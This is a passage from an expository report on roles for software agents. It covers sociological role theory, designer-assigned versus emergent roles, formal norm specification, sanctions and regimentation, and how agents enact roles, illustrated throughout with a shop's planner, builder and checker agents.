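# Roles for software agents: what they require, and whether designers assign them or agents form them

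## What is a role, and what are the two ways an agent can come to have one?

In the design of software agents, a role is a named set of expected behaviours that belongs to a position in a group. It covers what the holder must, may and must not do, and it remains when the holder changes. Judges, goalkeepers and treasurers have roles in this sense, and so do many software agents that work in groups. Either someone outside the group, usually its designer, defines and assigns the roles, or the agents form them as they work.

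A software agent is a program that pursues goals with some independence. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, borrow the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's test of "flexible autonomous action", which requires the program to respond to its surroundings, take the initiative and deal with other agents without a person directing every step. Parunak and Odell (2001), in *Representing Social Structures in UML*, define agents more briefly as software objects that can say "go" and "no". "Go" means that an agent can start work without a call from another program, and "no" means that its own goals can take priority over an outside instruction. Roles have a purpose because agents can say "no", whereas nobody needs to state expectations for a pocket calculator, which cannot act differently. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that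 share an environment and affect one another's work.

For example, a team of three such agents might look after a small shop's website, and the owner has asked for discount codes at the checkout. The planner must split the request into tasks and state how anyone could tell that each one is finished. It may rewrite the list when a task proves impossible, but it must not write code. The builder must write the code for the listed tasks and may ask the planner what a task means, but it must not approve its own work. The checker must run the tests on every change before approving it and may send a change back with reasons, but it must not repair the code itself, because then nobody would have checked the repair.

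Each of those clauses is a norm, a rule about what the holder of a role must, may or must not do and under what conditions. Designers have formal languages for writing norms, but plain English is enough here. Because agents can break norms, Boella and colleagues treat them as soft constraints, and they point out that a system built on norms has to watch for breaches and respond to them, for instance with a penalty. If the checker stalls overnight, the builder can still approve its own change, but the norm makes that approval a breach, which the owner can find and object to.

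Real teams look much like this one. CSIRO's *Role-based Cooperation*, a page in a catalogue of design patterns from Australia's national science agency, lists several teams of language models. XAgent has a planner, a dispatcher that hands out tasks, and tool agents that complete them. MetaGPT has architects, project managers and engineers who follow standard operating procedures. MedAgents gives its agents the roles of medical specialists such as cardiologists and surgeons.

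### What sociologists meant by the word

The word "role" comes from the theatre. Hardly any sociologists in the first decades of the twentieth century described people as holders of social roles, according to Jacobs (2017) in *How Role Replaced Personality as a Major Category of Sociology*. Sarbin and Turner, in *Role*, credit the philosopher George Herbert Mead and the Chicago sociologists with the first systematic use of the stage comparison, in the 1920s. The encyclopedia entry *Role Theory* puts the beginning in the early 1930s, when Mead, the psychologist Jacob Moreno and the anthropologist Ralph Linton worked on the idea independently and for different purposes.

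Software engineers would find Linton's version the most familiar. He called a position in society a status, and defined it as a collection of rights and duties. A role is the "dynamic" side of a status, what a person does to put those rights and duties into effect. Linton compared a status to the driver's seat of a car, where the wheel and pedals stay in place whichever member of the family is driving. He also noticed that societies ascribe some statuses at birth, such as a place in a royal line, and leave others open to competition and effort.

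Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn brought roles into the study of organizations in the 1960s, and described in steps how other people's expectations shape what an office-holder does. The people who depend on him have expectations of him and communicate some of them. He perceives some of what they communicate, and then he acts. Things can go wrong at each step. In the shop's team, for example, the planner expects full tests on every change, but its message to the checker reads "please check this quickly". The checker takes that as permission to skip the slow tests, and approves a faulty change. The planner's expectation was sound and the checker did what it understood the message to require, so the fault lies in how the expectation was communicated and understood. Kahn also studied what happens when powerful colleagues hold opposite expectations of the same person, which organizational researchers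 call role conflict.

By the time the social psychologist Bruce Biddle surveyed the field in 1979 and 1986, "role" had acquired too many meanings. Some writers used it for a position, others for the behaviour typical of people in that position, and others for shared expectations about that behaviour. Biddle's own account used all three. In it, people occupy positions, they and those around them hold expectations about how an occupant behaves, and these expectations help produce the behaviour. Definitions of agent roles have inherited the ambiguity, so this report uses "role" for the set of expectations and "enactment" of the role for what an agent actually does.

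Sociologists also disagreed about where the expectations come from, much as people later did about software. On the structural view, roles exist before the people who fill them. A newcomer takes on a role, learns what it demands and faces sanctions for departing from it. The best evidence for this view is that a school can replace every pupil, or an assembly line every worker, and still run much as before. Functionalists took the view furthest by explaining roles through their usefulness to society, and *Role Theory* records heavy criticism of them. Critics replied that norms often conflict and that behaviour can persist without being useful to anyone.

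The interactionist view starts from Mead. Its best-known advocate on this point, the sociologist Ralph Turner, argued that roles are seldom fully defined in advance. People act as if clear roles existed, guess at the role the other person is playing, try out a response and adjust. In doing so, they partly create the roles they believe they are following, a process Turner called role-making. He also argued that a role needs a counterpart. Nobody can be the compromiser in a group without antagonists. Somebody who acts like a leader becomes one only if others follow, and if they already follow someone else, they will call him a troublemaker for the same conduct. Turner saw armies and bureaucracies, where written rules settle most of this in advance, as a distorted special case. But he granted that rules fixing who plays which part secure the division of labour and spare everyone from working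 it out by trial and error.

Some of the interactionists' best material came from small-group experiments. In the late 1940s and 1950s, Robert Freed Bales at Harvard gave small groups of students with no appointed leader a problem to discuss. Observers classified every remark, using categories such as offering a suggestion, asking for information, agreeing, joking and showing irritation. After each meeting the members rated one another. Differences appeared quickly. One member tended to supply the ideas and push the discussion along, while another tended to be the best liked and to smooth over the friction this caused. Bales called the first a task specialist and the second a social-emotional specialist, though nobody had assigned either role.

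In the late 1960s, Peter Burke suspected that this split depended on whether group members accepted the task as worth pushing for. If they did, one person could drive the work and still be liked. He varied that acceptance in an experiment and found that the two kinds of leader were different people mainly when acceptance was low. The Harvard groups show that roles can form without anyone assigning them, but which roles form depends on the conditions of the group. A designer who hopes for a useful division of labour therefore cannot count on getting the one they intended.

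### From people to programs

Odell, Van Dyke Parunak and two colleagues (2004) described a group of agents as a set of interacting roles. They defined roles as "sets of normative behaviors" that agents can assume, and noted that an agent's roles may change over time. *Concept*, a page on the design method Gaia, adds that a role gives an agent a well-defined position in the organization, with expected behaviours attached to it.

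Three years earlier, in the 2001 paper, Parunak and Odell had defined a role rather differently, as a label for a recurring pattern of dependencies and interactions. Their example is a customer, who depends on a supplier for goods, while the supplier depends on the customer for money. Two thieves who prey on each other have the same dependencies, but they don't exchange the usual messages (an offer, an order with payment, a delivery). Two actors in a play could exchange those messages without needing the goods or the money, so identifying a customer requires both the dependencies and the messages. This definition is attractive because an outsider can apply it. Companies that trade online do not publish their agents' reasoning, so an analyst can only go by the agents' conduct.

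The two definitions diverge when nobody has written the role down, because a pattern is what agents do and a norm is what they ought to do. Turner used marriage to explain how a pattern becomes a norm among people. One partner arranges his or her habits around the other's. Neither has promised anything, but when the second partner suddenly changes, the arrangement fails and the first feels wronged. The regularity has become an expectation because the first partner came to rely on it.

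The test also works fairly well for software. Suppose the checker happens to look at changes to the payment page before all others. This is only specialization, a difference in what the members of a group actually do. If the builder starts submitting payment changes late in the day because it relies on a fast answer, and complains to the checker when the answer is slow, the habit has become part of the checker's role. An experiment in which agents end up doing different things therefore shows specialization, but it needs further evidence, such as reliance or complaint, to show a role in the full sense.

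A role is also easy to confuse with the agent that holds it. Ward and Henderson-Sellers (2009), in *Utilizing Dynamic Roles for Agents*, distinguish the two by state, the information that a running program keeps about itself and its work. Only the agent has state. The role specifies what to do, and the agent does it. If the owner replaces the language model behind the checker with a newer one, the shop has a new agent in the same role.

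A role also differs from a task in that it continues from one task to the next. "Add a discount field to the checkout page" is a task, and it ends when the field works. The builder's duty to leave approval to somebody else applies to that task and to later ones.

People most often confuse a language model's role with a persona, a described character such as "a meticulous engineer with twenty years of experience". A persona may change how a model writes and perhaps how carefully it works, but it does not determine the agent's duties to the others or what they may demand of it. Turner made a similar distinction when he said that a role is a type of actor and not a type of person, which is why very different people can play the same one. A role prompt, the text that states a model's role, often mixes role and persona. For example, the label "cardiologist" suggests a stock of knowledge and a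 manner of speaking, but it does not establish whether the cardiologist may overrule the surgeon. Somebody has to specify that or leave the agents to work it out.

Roles and agents are separate, so one agent can hold several roles and several agents can share one. Parunak and Odell give the example of a firm in a supply chain, which buys goods as a customer and sells them as a vendor; this combination is common enough to deserve its own name. In the shop, one agent could be both planner and checker, but it should not be both builder and checker, because the builder must not approve its own work. Three agents could all be builders. *Roles Before Objects*, an essay on program design, uses the theatre as an analogy and treats the choice of who plays a part as a separate "casting" decision. A director may want an understudy in case the actor falls ill, or may put two children in one long coat,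 one on the other's shoulders, to play a single adult.

### Assigned from outside or formed within

The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" for the two ways an agent can come to have a role also go back to Odell and his colleagues. As Ward and Henderson-Sellers report the contrast, developers impose exogenous roles at design time, whereas endogenous roles emerge by themselves. More broadly, roles are exogenous when somebody outside the group defines and assigns them, usually before the group starts to run, and endogenous when they form inside the group during the run without outside assignment.

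Both ways had advocates among the early agent engineers, and some engineers supported both. ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) quotes Parunak on the "ultimate agent vision", in which a developer only picks the agents and "they organize themselves to perform the required functionality". But Odell's group, which included Parunak, recommended exogenous roles because customers thought it too risky to rely on emergent behaviour and were more likely to accept exogenous roles. This recommendation was based on what customers would buy, and experiments would be needed to show which kind of team does better work.

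The contrast combines three questions that need to be separated before anyone can run such an experiment: who defines the content of the role, who decides which agent holds it, and whether this happens before or during the run. The first question is an old one. A second encyclopedia article titled *Role Theory* lists "which parties designate a role" among the issues that functionalism left to sociology. The answers to the three questions can vary independently. For example, the shop's owner might order the builder and the checker to swap places halfway through a job, which is assignment from outside, but during the run.

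Four versions of the shop's team show the range from roles that designers assign to roles that agents form. In the first, the designer writes three role descriptions and assigns each to a particular agent. In the second, the designer writes the same descriptions but leaves them in a shared file, and each agent picks one when work begins. In the third, the team starts as a single agent, which reads the owner's request, decides what help it needs, writes a role for each helper and starts the helpers. In the fourth, three identical agents have access to the code and receive the owner's request, but are told nothing about roles.

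| Team | Who defines the content? | Who decides the holder? | Before or during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | The designer | The designer | Before |
| Fixed list | The designer | Each agent, for itself | Content before, holder during |
| Managing agent | One agent in the group | The same agent | During |
| No roles given | The agents, through their work | The agents, through their work | During |

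Only the first and last teams are pure cases. The fixed list corresponds to what Ward and Henderson-Sellers call a role library, a store of role definitions that agents can consult and adopt from while the system runs. Its roles are exogenous in content but endogenous in allocation, since the agents decide, within limits, who fills roles that somebody else defined. Calling these agents "self-organizing" would credit them with somebody else's division of labour. The library that Ward and Henderson-Sellers propose is a little looser than the plain list in the shop, since it also specifies how far agents may modify the listed behaviours.

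The roles that the managing agent gives its helpers are harder to classify. They are endogenous to the group, because no person wrote or assigned them, but to a helper they are as imposed as a designer's would be. The definition depends on whether roles come from inside or outside the group, so this counts as emergence, though it is centralized and has little in common with what happened among Bales's students.

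The mixed cases help in interpreting evidence. Suppose the team without roles finishes the discount codes sooner than the team with assigned ones. Its agents may have found a better set of roles than planner, builder and checker, kept roughly that set but matched it better to the members, or gained only by deciding late, once they had seen the code. Comparing the first team with the fourth cannot separate these explanations, because all three answers change at once. Comparing the first with the second comes closer, because the content stays fixed.

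*Multi-agent role allocation* (Campbell and Wu, 2011), a survey of methods for matching agents to roles, also distinguishes explicitly from implicitly defined roles. An explicit role has a name and a description somewhere in the system, which agents or their designer can refer to. An implicit role has neither, and an observer has to infer it from how the agents behave. Both assigned and emergent roles can be explicit or implicit, although assigned roles are often explicit and emergent roles often implicit. For example, a designer can implicitly assign an agent the role of checker by giving it only a tool for running tests, without ever mentioning checking. Three agents that began as equals can also make their emergent roles explicit by agreeing on a division of labour and writing it into a file, where the shop's owner can read it.

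## How is a role written down so that software can follow it?

A person who reads that the checker must run the tests on every change will work out the details left unstated, such as how soon to run them and what to do when the test machine is down. Agent programs from around 2000 could not reliably do this, so their designers wrote roles in notations with fixed slots. These notations differ mainly in which slots they have.

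### What a role description contains

The design method Gaia has one of the plainest schemes for describing a role. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, by Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, compares a role to an office such as prime minister and describes it by its responsibilities, permissions and protocols. Responsibilities include liveness conditions, which require that something good happens, and safety conditions, which require that something bad never happens. Permissions state what information the holder may read, change or generate. A protocol is a pattern of interaction with other roles, such as an auction between a seller and bidders. *The Gaia2JADE Process for Multi-Agent Systems Development*, by Moraitis and Spanoudakis, uses a later version of Gaia that adds activities, which are tasks an agent performs without interacting with other agents.

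Wooldridge and colleagues' running example is a coffee filler, which keeps a pot full for a group of workers. It may read which machine it looks after and whether that machine is empty, and it may change the recorded stock of coffee. Its safety condition is that the stock never runs out. Its liveness condition is a formula:

CoffeeFiller = (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω

A dot means "followed by", and ω means that the sequence repeats for ever. The agent fills the pot, tells the workers, checks the stock, waits until the pot is empty and starts again. With a vertical bar for "or", the same notation can describe the checker in the shop's team:

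Checker = (AwaitChange . RunTests . (Approve | SendBack))^ω

RunTests is an activity because the checker does it alone. SendBack is a protocol because the builder has to receive the change and the reasons. A suitable safety condition would be that no approved change has a failing test. Writing the formula also reveals questions that the English version did not answer, such as what the checker does if the builder withdraws a change while the tests are running.

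Moraitis and Spanoudakis turned descriptions like these into Java programs. The name on the left of the formula becomes a block of code for the whole role, and each name on the right becomes a smaller block inside it. Developers write the smallest blocks first. They must also decide what the program does if a safety condition fails, for every such condition. For example, it might send a message to an administrator.

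This gets the role running, but mostly as part of the agent's own code. Wooldridge and colleagues accept that, because they treat roles as tools of analysis that need no direct counterpart in the finished system. But if the shop's owner wants to change the checker's duties, the owner has to find every place in the program that depends on the old ones. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, make the same complaint about laws and regulations. If developers keep no explicit record of a rule, they have to go back through a long chain of design decisions when the rule changes.

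The first version of Gaia was also meant for systems with fewer than a hundred agents and no true conflict among them. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge argue in *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems* that describing single roles is not enough once unknown agents with their own interests can join. One of their examples is software for running an academic conference, where an author might try to review their own paper. The rule against this doesn't belong to either the author's role or the reviewer's, because each is harmless without the other. They therefore add organizational rules, which hold across roles. The shop's ban on one agent being both builder and checker is one such rule.

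### Keeping the role outside the agent

A role that is to outlast its holder has to be stored outside the holder. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel build their model of agents, groups and roles on this principle in *From Agents to Organizations*. Their description of an organization specifies what its members should do, but not how. It contains no code for an agent to run and does not mention beliefs, goals or intentions, so it stays the same whether the agent is as simple as an ant or as clever as a person.

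The model has only a handful of rules. Every agent belongs to at least one group and plays at least one role in it. Roles are local to groups, and an agent has to request the role it wants. Two agents can communicate only if they share a group:

x sends a message to y ⇒ there is a group g such that member(x, g) and member(y, g)

Designers can also link roles, so that whoever is a delegate in a local group automatically becomes a representative in a larger one.

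Ferber and colleagues proposed the rule about messages in response to platforms on which any agent could contact any other, so each agent had to check for itself whom it was dealing with. Under the rule, the shop's owner could put the planner, builder and checker in one group, and the planner and an agent from the payment company in a second. The payment company's agent then could not contact the builder, and nobody would have to program the builder to ignore it.

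The main practical gain is that agents can be replaced. Ferber and colleagues compare joining a group to plugging a component into a framework. In the shop, a new checker takes over the old one's duties and contacts without the owner having to extract them from the old agent. The separation also suits groups whose members come from different companies, because no company needs to see inside another's agent. Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations*, add that an organization has objectives above the level of any single agent and needs a structure outside its agents to achieve them over a longer period.

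When an agent leaves, a written record of roles helps the remaining agents in the same way whether a designer assigned the roles or the agents recorded their own division of labour. The reasons for keeping roles outside the agent's code therefore only partly support having a designer assign them.

### Tying roles to work and to other agents

Membership of a group and the name of a role do not yet tell an agent what to work on. The Moise+ model, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, set out, handles this with three separate specifications. The structural one covers groups, roles and the links between them. It also covers which roles are compatible and how many holders each may have, according to *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS* (2009), a set of slides on the model. The functional one covers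 the goals of the whole system, the plans for reaching them, and missions, which are the parts of that work an agent can commit to. The deontic one, named after the logic of obligation and permission, connects the other two:

obl(role, mission, time): the holder of the role ought to commit to the mission in these periods

per(role, mission, time): the holder may commit to the mission in these periods

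An obligation always implies the matching permission. In the shop, obl(checker, verify-changes, weekdays) would require whichever agent is the checker to verify changes on weekdays. If the owner buys a new testing tool, only the plan for verifying changes has to be rewritten, and the checker's position and duty stay the same. Neither the obligation formula nor the permission formula expresses a prohibition directly. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues point out in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that the original software for Moise+ also allowed violations without any built-in response to them. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* adds sanctions to the model.

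In OperA, a framework by Virginia Dignum, an agent takes up a role by agreeing to a social contract, which names the agent, the role and any special clauses. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, whose own framework OMNI builds on OperA, give two examples from a conference. An agent called Anne joins the committee that reviews papers and accepts the role as written, so the list of special clauses in its contract is empty. Another agent, Bob, negotiates a limit of three papers instead of the usual five. The designer need not create a second role for Bob, and anyone who later judges Bob's work can see that three reviews fulfil its contract, though not the standard one.

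OMNI also connects each norm to the values it serves and to the procedures that carry it out. This includes replacing norms that nobody can check. For example, a conference wants reviewers to judge papers only by their quality, but it cannot observe why a reviewer reached a decision, so it can require reviewers to give objective reasons instead. A biased reviewer may well find respectable reasons, but the organizers can at least see whether the reasons are there. The shop's owner would have to replace "look at every change carefully" in the same way, perhaps by requiring a comment on each changed file.

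Electronic institutions set the strictest limits on what agents may say to one another. Designers specify the permitted dialogue in a formal framework called ISLANDER, and a platform called AMELI runs it. According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, an agent's only autonomy is to accept or reject the protocol. If the shop were an electronic institution, the checker might be able to reply to a change only with "approved" or "sent back". It could not ask the builder what an odd line of code was for unless the designer had included that question in the protocol.

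A role can also be written as a set of promises to particular parties. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, use the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result): if the condition holds, the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result. A committee member's duty to review is C(member, chair, paper assigned, paper reviewed). The commitment becomes active when the chair assigns a paper, and the member fulfils it by reviewing the paper. Moise+'s formula for an obligation has no slot for a creditor. Including one makes clear who is entitled to complain and who can release the debtor from a standing duty, such as keeping the conference's website running.

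This form also lets a designer look for contradictions before the software runs. Two commitments of the same agent conflict if their conditions can both hold at once but their results cannot. Suppose the checker has committed to the owner that it will approve every urgent change the same day, and that no change will be approved before it passes the tests. If the tests on an urgent change don't finish that day, the checker has to break one of these commitments. The designer can fix this by narrowing the first commitment's condition to urgent changes that have passed the tests.

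Some conflicts cannot be repaired this way. Günay and Yolum describe a conference with blind review, where committee members must not see the authors' names. Whoever assigns papers to reviewers has to see those names, so nobody can fulfil a committee member role that also includes this task. If the chair has the task instead, each role is consistent, but the same agent cannot hold both. The check also finds only logical conflicts, so it would miss the problem with a committee member who has five papers to review and time for only three.

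### The checker's role, norm by norm

Taken together, these schemes give a norm up to six parts: the role it applies to, a deontic operator (must, may or must not), an action or state, a condition, a deadline and a sanction. Three norms for the checker could look like this:

| Part | Obligation | Permission | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Checker | Checker | Checker |
| Operator | Must | May | Must not |
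| Action or state | Run all tests and record the results | Send the change back with reasons | Edit the code in the change |
| Condition | The builder has submitted a change | The checker has found a fault | None |
| Deadline | Two hours after submission | Before approval | None; it holds as long as the role does |
| Sanction | The checker loses its next assignment | None | The checker loses its right to approve that change |

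The deadline matters most for the obligation. Without one, the checker could put off the tests indefinitely without being in breach, because it could always run them later. The permission needs no sanction, since an agent does nothing wrong by not using it. It means that the builder has no grounds for complaint when the checker returns a faulty change.

A program cannot do much with the word "must", so OMNI translates norms into statements about violations, using a method by the logician John-Jules Meyer. Let V mean that a violation has occurred, and let [a]V mean that V holds after action a. Then:

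- a is forbidden: [a]V
- a is permitted: not [a]V
- a is obligatory: [not a]V

For an obligation with a deadline, the rule becomes "if a has not been done, then V holds once the deadline passes". Software can test this without any concept of duty, by checking whether the builder submitted a change, whether a test result exists and whether two hours have passed.

OMNI then attaches a response to each violation and lists the roles responsible for noticing it. A committee member who misses a review deadline comes off the committee's list, and the organizers assign the paper to another reviewer so that it still gets reviewed. The shop's table includes neither a response to violations nor the roles responsible for noticing them. If the checker misses its two-hour deadline, someone has to notice, and someone still has to test the change.

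### What happens at a breach

A designer can deal with a forbidden action by making it impossible, which is called regimentation, or by letting it happen and responding afterwards. Dastani and colleagues designed a small programming language that supports both. Each program lists the agents, the initial facts, the effects of each action, "counts-as" rules that identify violations, and sanction rules. The agents can be written in any other language and don't need to understand the norms.

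Their example is a passenger at a train station who should buy a ticket before going on to the platform. At the start the passenger is not on the platform, not in the train and has no ticket. The program then handles a breach as follows:

1. The passenger enters the platform. The program works out the new facts: on the platform, no ticket.
2. A counts-as rule matches these facts and records an ordinary violation.
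3. A sanction rule matches the violation and adds a fine of ten euros to the facts. The passenger is still on the platform.
4. The passenger tries to board the train. The program works out what the facts would be: in the train, no ticket.
5. Another counts-as rule classes this state as a special violation that the language never allows to hold. The program rejects the action, and the passenger stays on the platform.
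6. The passenger buys a ticket and tries again. No rule matches now, and boarding succeeds.

The program recomputes violations after every action, so the first violation disappears once the passenger has a ticket. The fine remains because it is recorded as a fact about the station, and no action in the program removes it. The designer can also choose the response to a violation separately for each norm. To fine ticketless passengers on the train instead of blocking them, the designer would change the boarding rule and add a second fine.

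The same choice arises in the shop when the checker stalls overnight and the builder tries to approve its own change. With regimentation, the system refuses the approval, so the change waits until morning. If the discount codes were due at midnight, they are late. With monitoring and sanctions, the approval goes through, a rule marks it as a violation, and the builder loses its access to the live site until the owner reviews the case. The codes appear on time, but any faults in them also reach the live site.

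Dastani and colleagues prefer to keep violations possible. They argue that regimentation drastically reduces the agents' autonomy and that tolerating violations makes a system more flexible. This argument is convincing for the platform, where a fine can make up for most of the harm. It is much less convincing for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the shop's customer records.

Unlike regimentation, sanctions also depend on the system observing the breach and, in the case of fines, on how the agent makes decisions. A fine deters only an agent that takes fines into account when it decides what to do. A program that doesn't will keep breaking the rule and paying the ten euros every day. Sanctioning such a program is worthwhile only if the sanction repairs the damage or removes the program from the role.

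Regimentation uses gates, which can stop an agent from acting but cannot make it act, so it cannot ensure that the checker runs the tests. At most, a designer can turn that obligation into a prohibition on releasing any change without a test result. This protects the customers, but the tests may remain undone, so the designer still needs to set a deadline and specify what happens if the checker never starts.

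### How much to leave open

The more completely a designer specifies a role, the less the agent in it can contribute. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues accept this objection and use it to decide where specification should stop. If designers keep dividing a role's objectives into smaller ones, eventually only one procedure will meet those objectives. The agent is then an ordinary program that cannot react when circumstances change, and there is little reason to use an agent at all. They are just as critical of the opposite approach, in which behaviour emerges from the agents' interactions and nobody can predict what the whole system will do. They consider that unpredictability unacceptable in places like hospitals and courts.

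As a compromise, OMNI specifies landmarks, which are states that the agents must reach, and lets the agents decide how to reach them. It also links each procedure to the norm behind it. Suppose the checker's procedure is to run the tests on a particular server, and the server is down. A checker that can trace the procedure to the norm "no untested change goes live" may run the tests on another machine, while one that has only the procedure cannot continue. OMNI accepts both agents that can reason about norms and agents that can only follow procedures.

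The objection is therefore strongest against detailed procedures. A prohibition such as "the builder must not approve its own work" rules out one action and leaves the builder free to decide how to write the code. A designer can strictly enforce such prohibitions without taking away much of the agent's initiative, as long as there are only a few.

With language models, the specification is often just a role prompt. The owner might write: "You are the checker. Run all tests on each change within two hours. You may send changes back with reasons. Do not edit the code." A language model can apply these sentences without anyone translating them into violations and deadlines, and it can fill in some of what they leave out. For example, if the server is down, it may look for another one even if nobody has linked that procedure to a norm.

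But the prompt is only text that the model reads, and it doesn't enforce the role. If the checker has a tool for editing files, it can make a one-line repair itself when that seems quicker than sending the change back, and no rule blocks the edit or classes it as a violation. Nothing checks the prompt for contradictions either, so it can require same-day approval of urgent changes and also forbid approval of untested ones. The conflict can go unnoticed until an urgent change needs a test that can't finish that day.

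Besides writing the prompt, the owner can regiment the prohibition by withholding the editing tool, or monitor it with a short script that compares each edit with the list of roles. An owner who relies on the prompt alone will discover a forbidden edit only by reading the change history or when a customer's discount code fails. It would take experiments to show whether such measures improve a team's work.

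## What happens when an agent takes up a role?

A role description, whether a formula or a prompt, changes nothing until an agent acts on it. Taking up a role needs some care when the role and the agent come from different people. In *Role-assignment in open agent societies*, Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003) had in mind programs such as a personal assistant that shops on the internet. It joins an online auction, acts as a buyer for a while and leaves. The auction house wrote the buyer's role without knowing this assistant, and the assistant's programmer may never have heard of the auction house. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum therefore tried to determine when an agent can enact a role, how roles and agents can relate to each other, and what has to change in an agent when it enters such a system.

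The two most important conditions for taking up a role are that the agent's own goals allow it to pursue the role's goals and that it can do what the role requires.

### The agent's goals and the role's

Ward and Henderson-Sellers use "goal" for what an agent wants and "target" for what a role should bring about. An agent has a reason to adopt a role if reaching the target brings it closer to its goal, even by a detour. They compare this to tacking, where a boat zigzags to sail against the wind. The shopping assistant wants a cheap camera, and the buyer's target is to win an auction and pay. Paying uses up money that the assistant would rather keep, but it gets the camera. An assistant that bids only to find out what cameras sell for, and never intends to pay, should not become a buyer, because its goal contradicts the target.

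Programmers can give an existing agent a component for making decisions about roles. The component described in *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) lists the roles the agent could enact given its goals. The agent's reasoning rules then determine whether it enacts one of them, drops a role it already has, commits to an objective or sends a message to another agent.

An agent's own goals can compete with those of its role even when the two don't contradict each other. In *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2007) describe a role as if it were an agent, with beliefs that represent its expertise and goals that represent its responsibilities. Whoever plays the role has to act as if it had those beliefs and goals, whatever its own may be. Each agent also has a priority order for settling conflicts between goals. In their worked example, the player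 ranks its own goals first, the institution's next and the role's last, while the role's profile has the reverse order. Such a player will fulfil the role's responsibilities only when they don't conflict with its own goals or the institution's.

### Taking on a role and acting on it

An agent can have a role without acting on it, just as a teacher at home with her children is still a teacher. Agent programmers therefore distinguish four operations. Enacting a role means taking it on, and deacting it means giving it up. Activating a role means starting to act on it, and deactivating it means setting it aside without giving it up. Odell and Van Dyke Parunak call much the same operations classify, declassify, activate and suspend, respectively.

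Suppose the shop's checker is out of service for a week. The shop has recently taken on a second builder, the newcomer, and the owner relaxes the ban on being both builder and checker. The original builder may stand in as checker, but only for changes that the newcomer has written. Let this builder be a program made up of beliefs, goals and plans, as in the agent programming language 3APL, and let it act on one role at a time. The operations could then work as follows:

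| Operation | Goals | Beliefs | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enact checker | The builder stores the checker's goals but does not pursue them yet | It now believes that it is the checker and knows about the two-hour deadline | Its plan for the discount field keeps running |
| Deactivate builder, activate checker | It sets its building goals aside and tries to decide on every waiting change | It learns which changes are waiting and how their tests turn out | It saves the half-finished plan for the discount field and starts a plan for testing |
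| Deactivate checker, activate builder | It sets the checking goals aside and returns to its building goals | It keeps what it has learned | It resumes the saved plan |
| Deact checker | It deletes the checker's goals | It no longer believes that it is the checker, but it remembers the code it read | It deletes any plans that served only those goals |

An agent that gives up a role loses the role's duties and authority but keeps the beliefs it gained in it. After the week ends, the builder has no right to approve anything, but it still knows which tests the checker runs and what kinds of fault they miss. When such knowledge is sensitive, like the authors' names in a blind review, the organization has to be careful about who gets the role.

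The builder might also drop the checker role with two changes still untested. The two-hour deadline applies to whoever is the checker, and there may be no checker for a few hours. Ward and Henderson-Sellers allow for this with postconditions, which describe the state the agent and its surroundings must be in immediately after it drops the role. The owner could require an empty queue, or a message that hands the remaining changes to the next checker.

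### What the agent has to bring

In *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018), an agent can play a role only if it has the necessary capabilities. Someone then has to state what these are. An extension of OperA, the framework in which agents take up roles by contract, sorts them into what the holder must be able to do, perceive, say and achieve. The checker's list could be:

- cap_checker(ableToDo, run the tests)
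- cap_checker(ableToPerceive, the test results)
- cap_checker(ableToSay, the reasons for sending a change back)
- cap_checker(ableToAchieve, a decision on every change within two hours)

Each line is shorthand for an obligation. The first one, for example, means O_checker(ableToDo(run the tests)), and it binds the agent for as long as it has the role. Treating ability as an obligation settles what happens when an agent loses a capability partway through. If the checker's password for the test server expires, the checker is in breach but remains the checker, and the owner can renew the password. Ward and Henderson-Sellers instead treat a condition that must hold throughout as an invariant. When it fails, the role becomes invalid and the agent drops it. The shop would then have no checker until somebody else took over. That seems too drastic for an expired password, though it would be the safer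 rule for an agent that controls a crane, for example.

OperA leaves admission to a gatekeeper, an agent that the organization's designer programs. The OperA extension sets out the admission procedure for a simulated world in which robots collect coloured blocks from several rooms and deliver them in a prescribed order. Searchers find the blocks and report their colours and locations, and deliverers carry them. A robot that wants to be a searcher sends the gatekeeper a request. The gatekeeper then asks whether the robot has each required capability, such as going to a place, seeing colours and reporting findings. If the robot answers yes every time, it becomes a searcher. Otherwise, the gatekeeper turns it down.

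Under this rule, a robot that lacks even one required capability cannot take the role, so the role may stay empty even when a nearly suitable candidate is available. The designer can relax the rule by requiring only a minimum number of capabilities, or only the most important ones. The gatekeeper can also suggest another role, such as deliverer for a robot that cannot recognize colours. Choosing the best of several qualified candidates is a separate problem that requires comparing whole teams.

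A more serious weakness is that the gatekeeper relies on the candidate's own answers. It could instead ask for a certificate from a trusted third party, consult the candidate's reputation or arrange a trial run. It could also demand the candidate's code and verify it mathematically, but the designers considered this probably the least attractive method because it is much more complex. A trial is easiest for the shop. The owner could give the builder five old changes, two with known faults, and see which ones it sends back. This would show that the builder can find faults of that kind, but not whether it still looks for them when its own discount field is due in an hour. That depends on its priorities, and the owner can learn it only by monitoring the builder's work after admission.

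Two agents can pass the same trial and still enact the role differently. Ward and Henderson-Sellers borrow a comparison from Odell's group, who liken a role to a script that each actor interprets. One checker might return a faulty change after ten minutes with a one-line explanation. Another might use most of the two hours and comment on every file. Both have run all the tests, recorded the results and given reasons, so neither has broken a norm, though the builders will probably prefer one of them.

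The author of a role may want to limit such differences. In the role library that Ward and Henderson-Sellers propose, each entry specifies how an agent may adopt it:

- exactly as written
- with changes to how the agent does the work, but not to how others deal with it
- with changes to both
- only as an abstract outline, from which agents with the right authority derive roles of their own

They expected agents to take up a role without changing it in the large majority of cases. They also thought that malicious agents could most easily abuse changes to how others deal with the role. The abstract outline comes closest to letting agents form their own roles, though somebody else still sets the limits.

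### What the role adds

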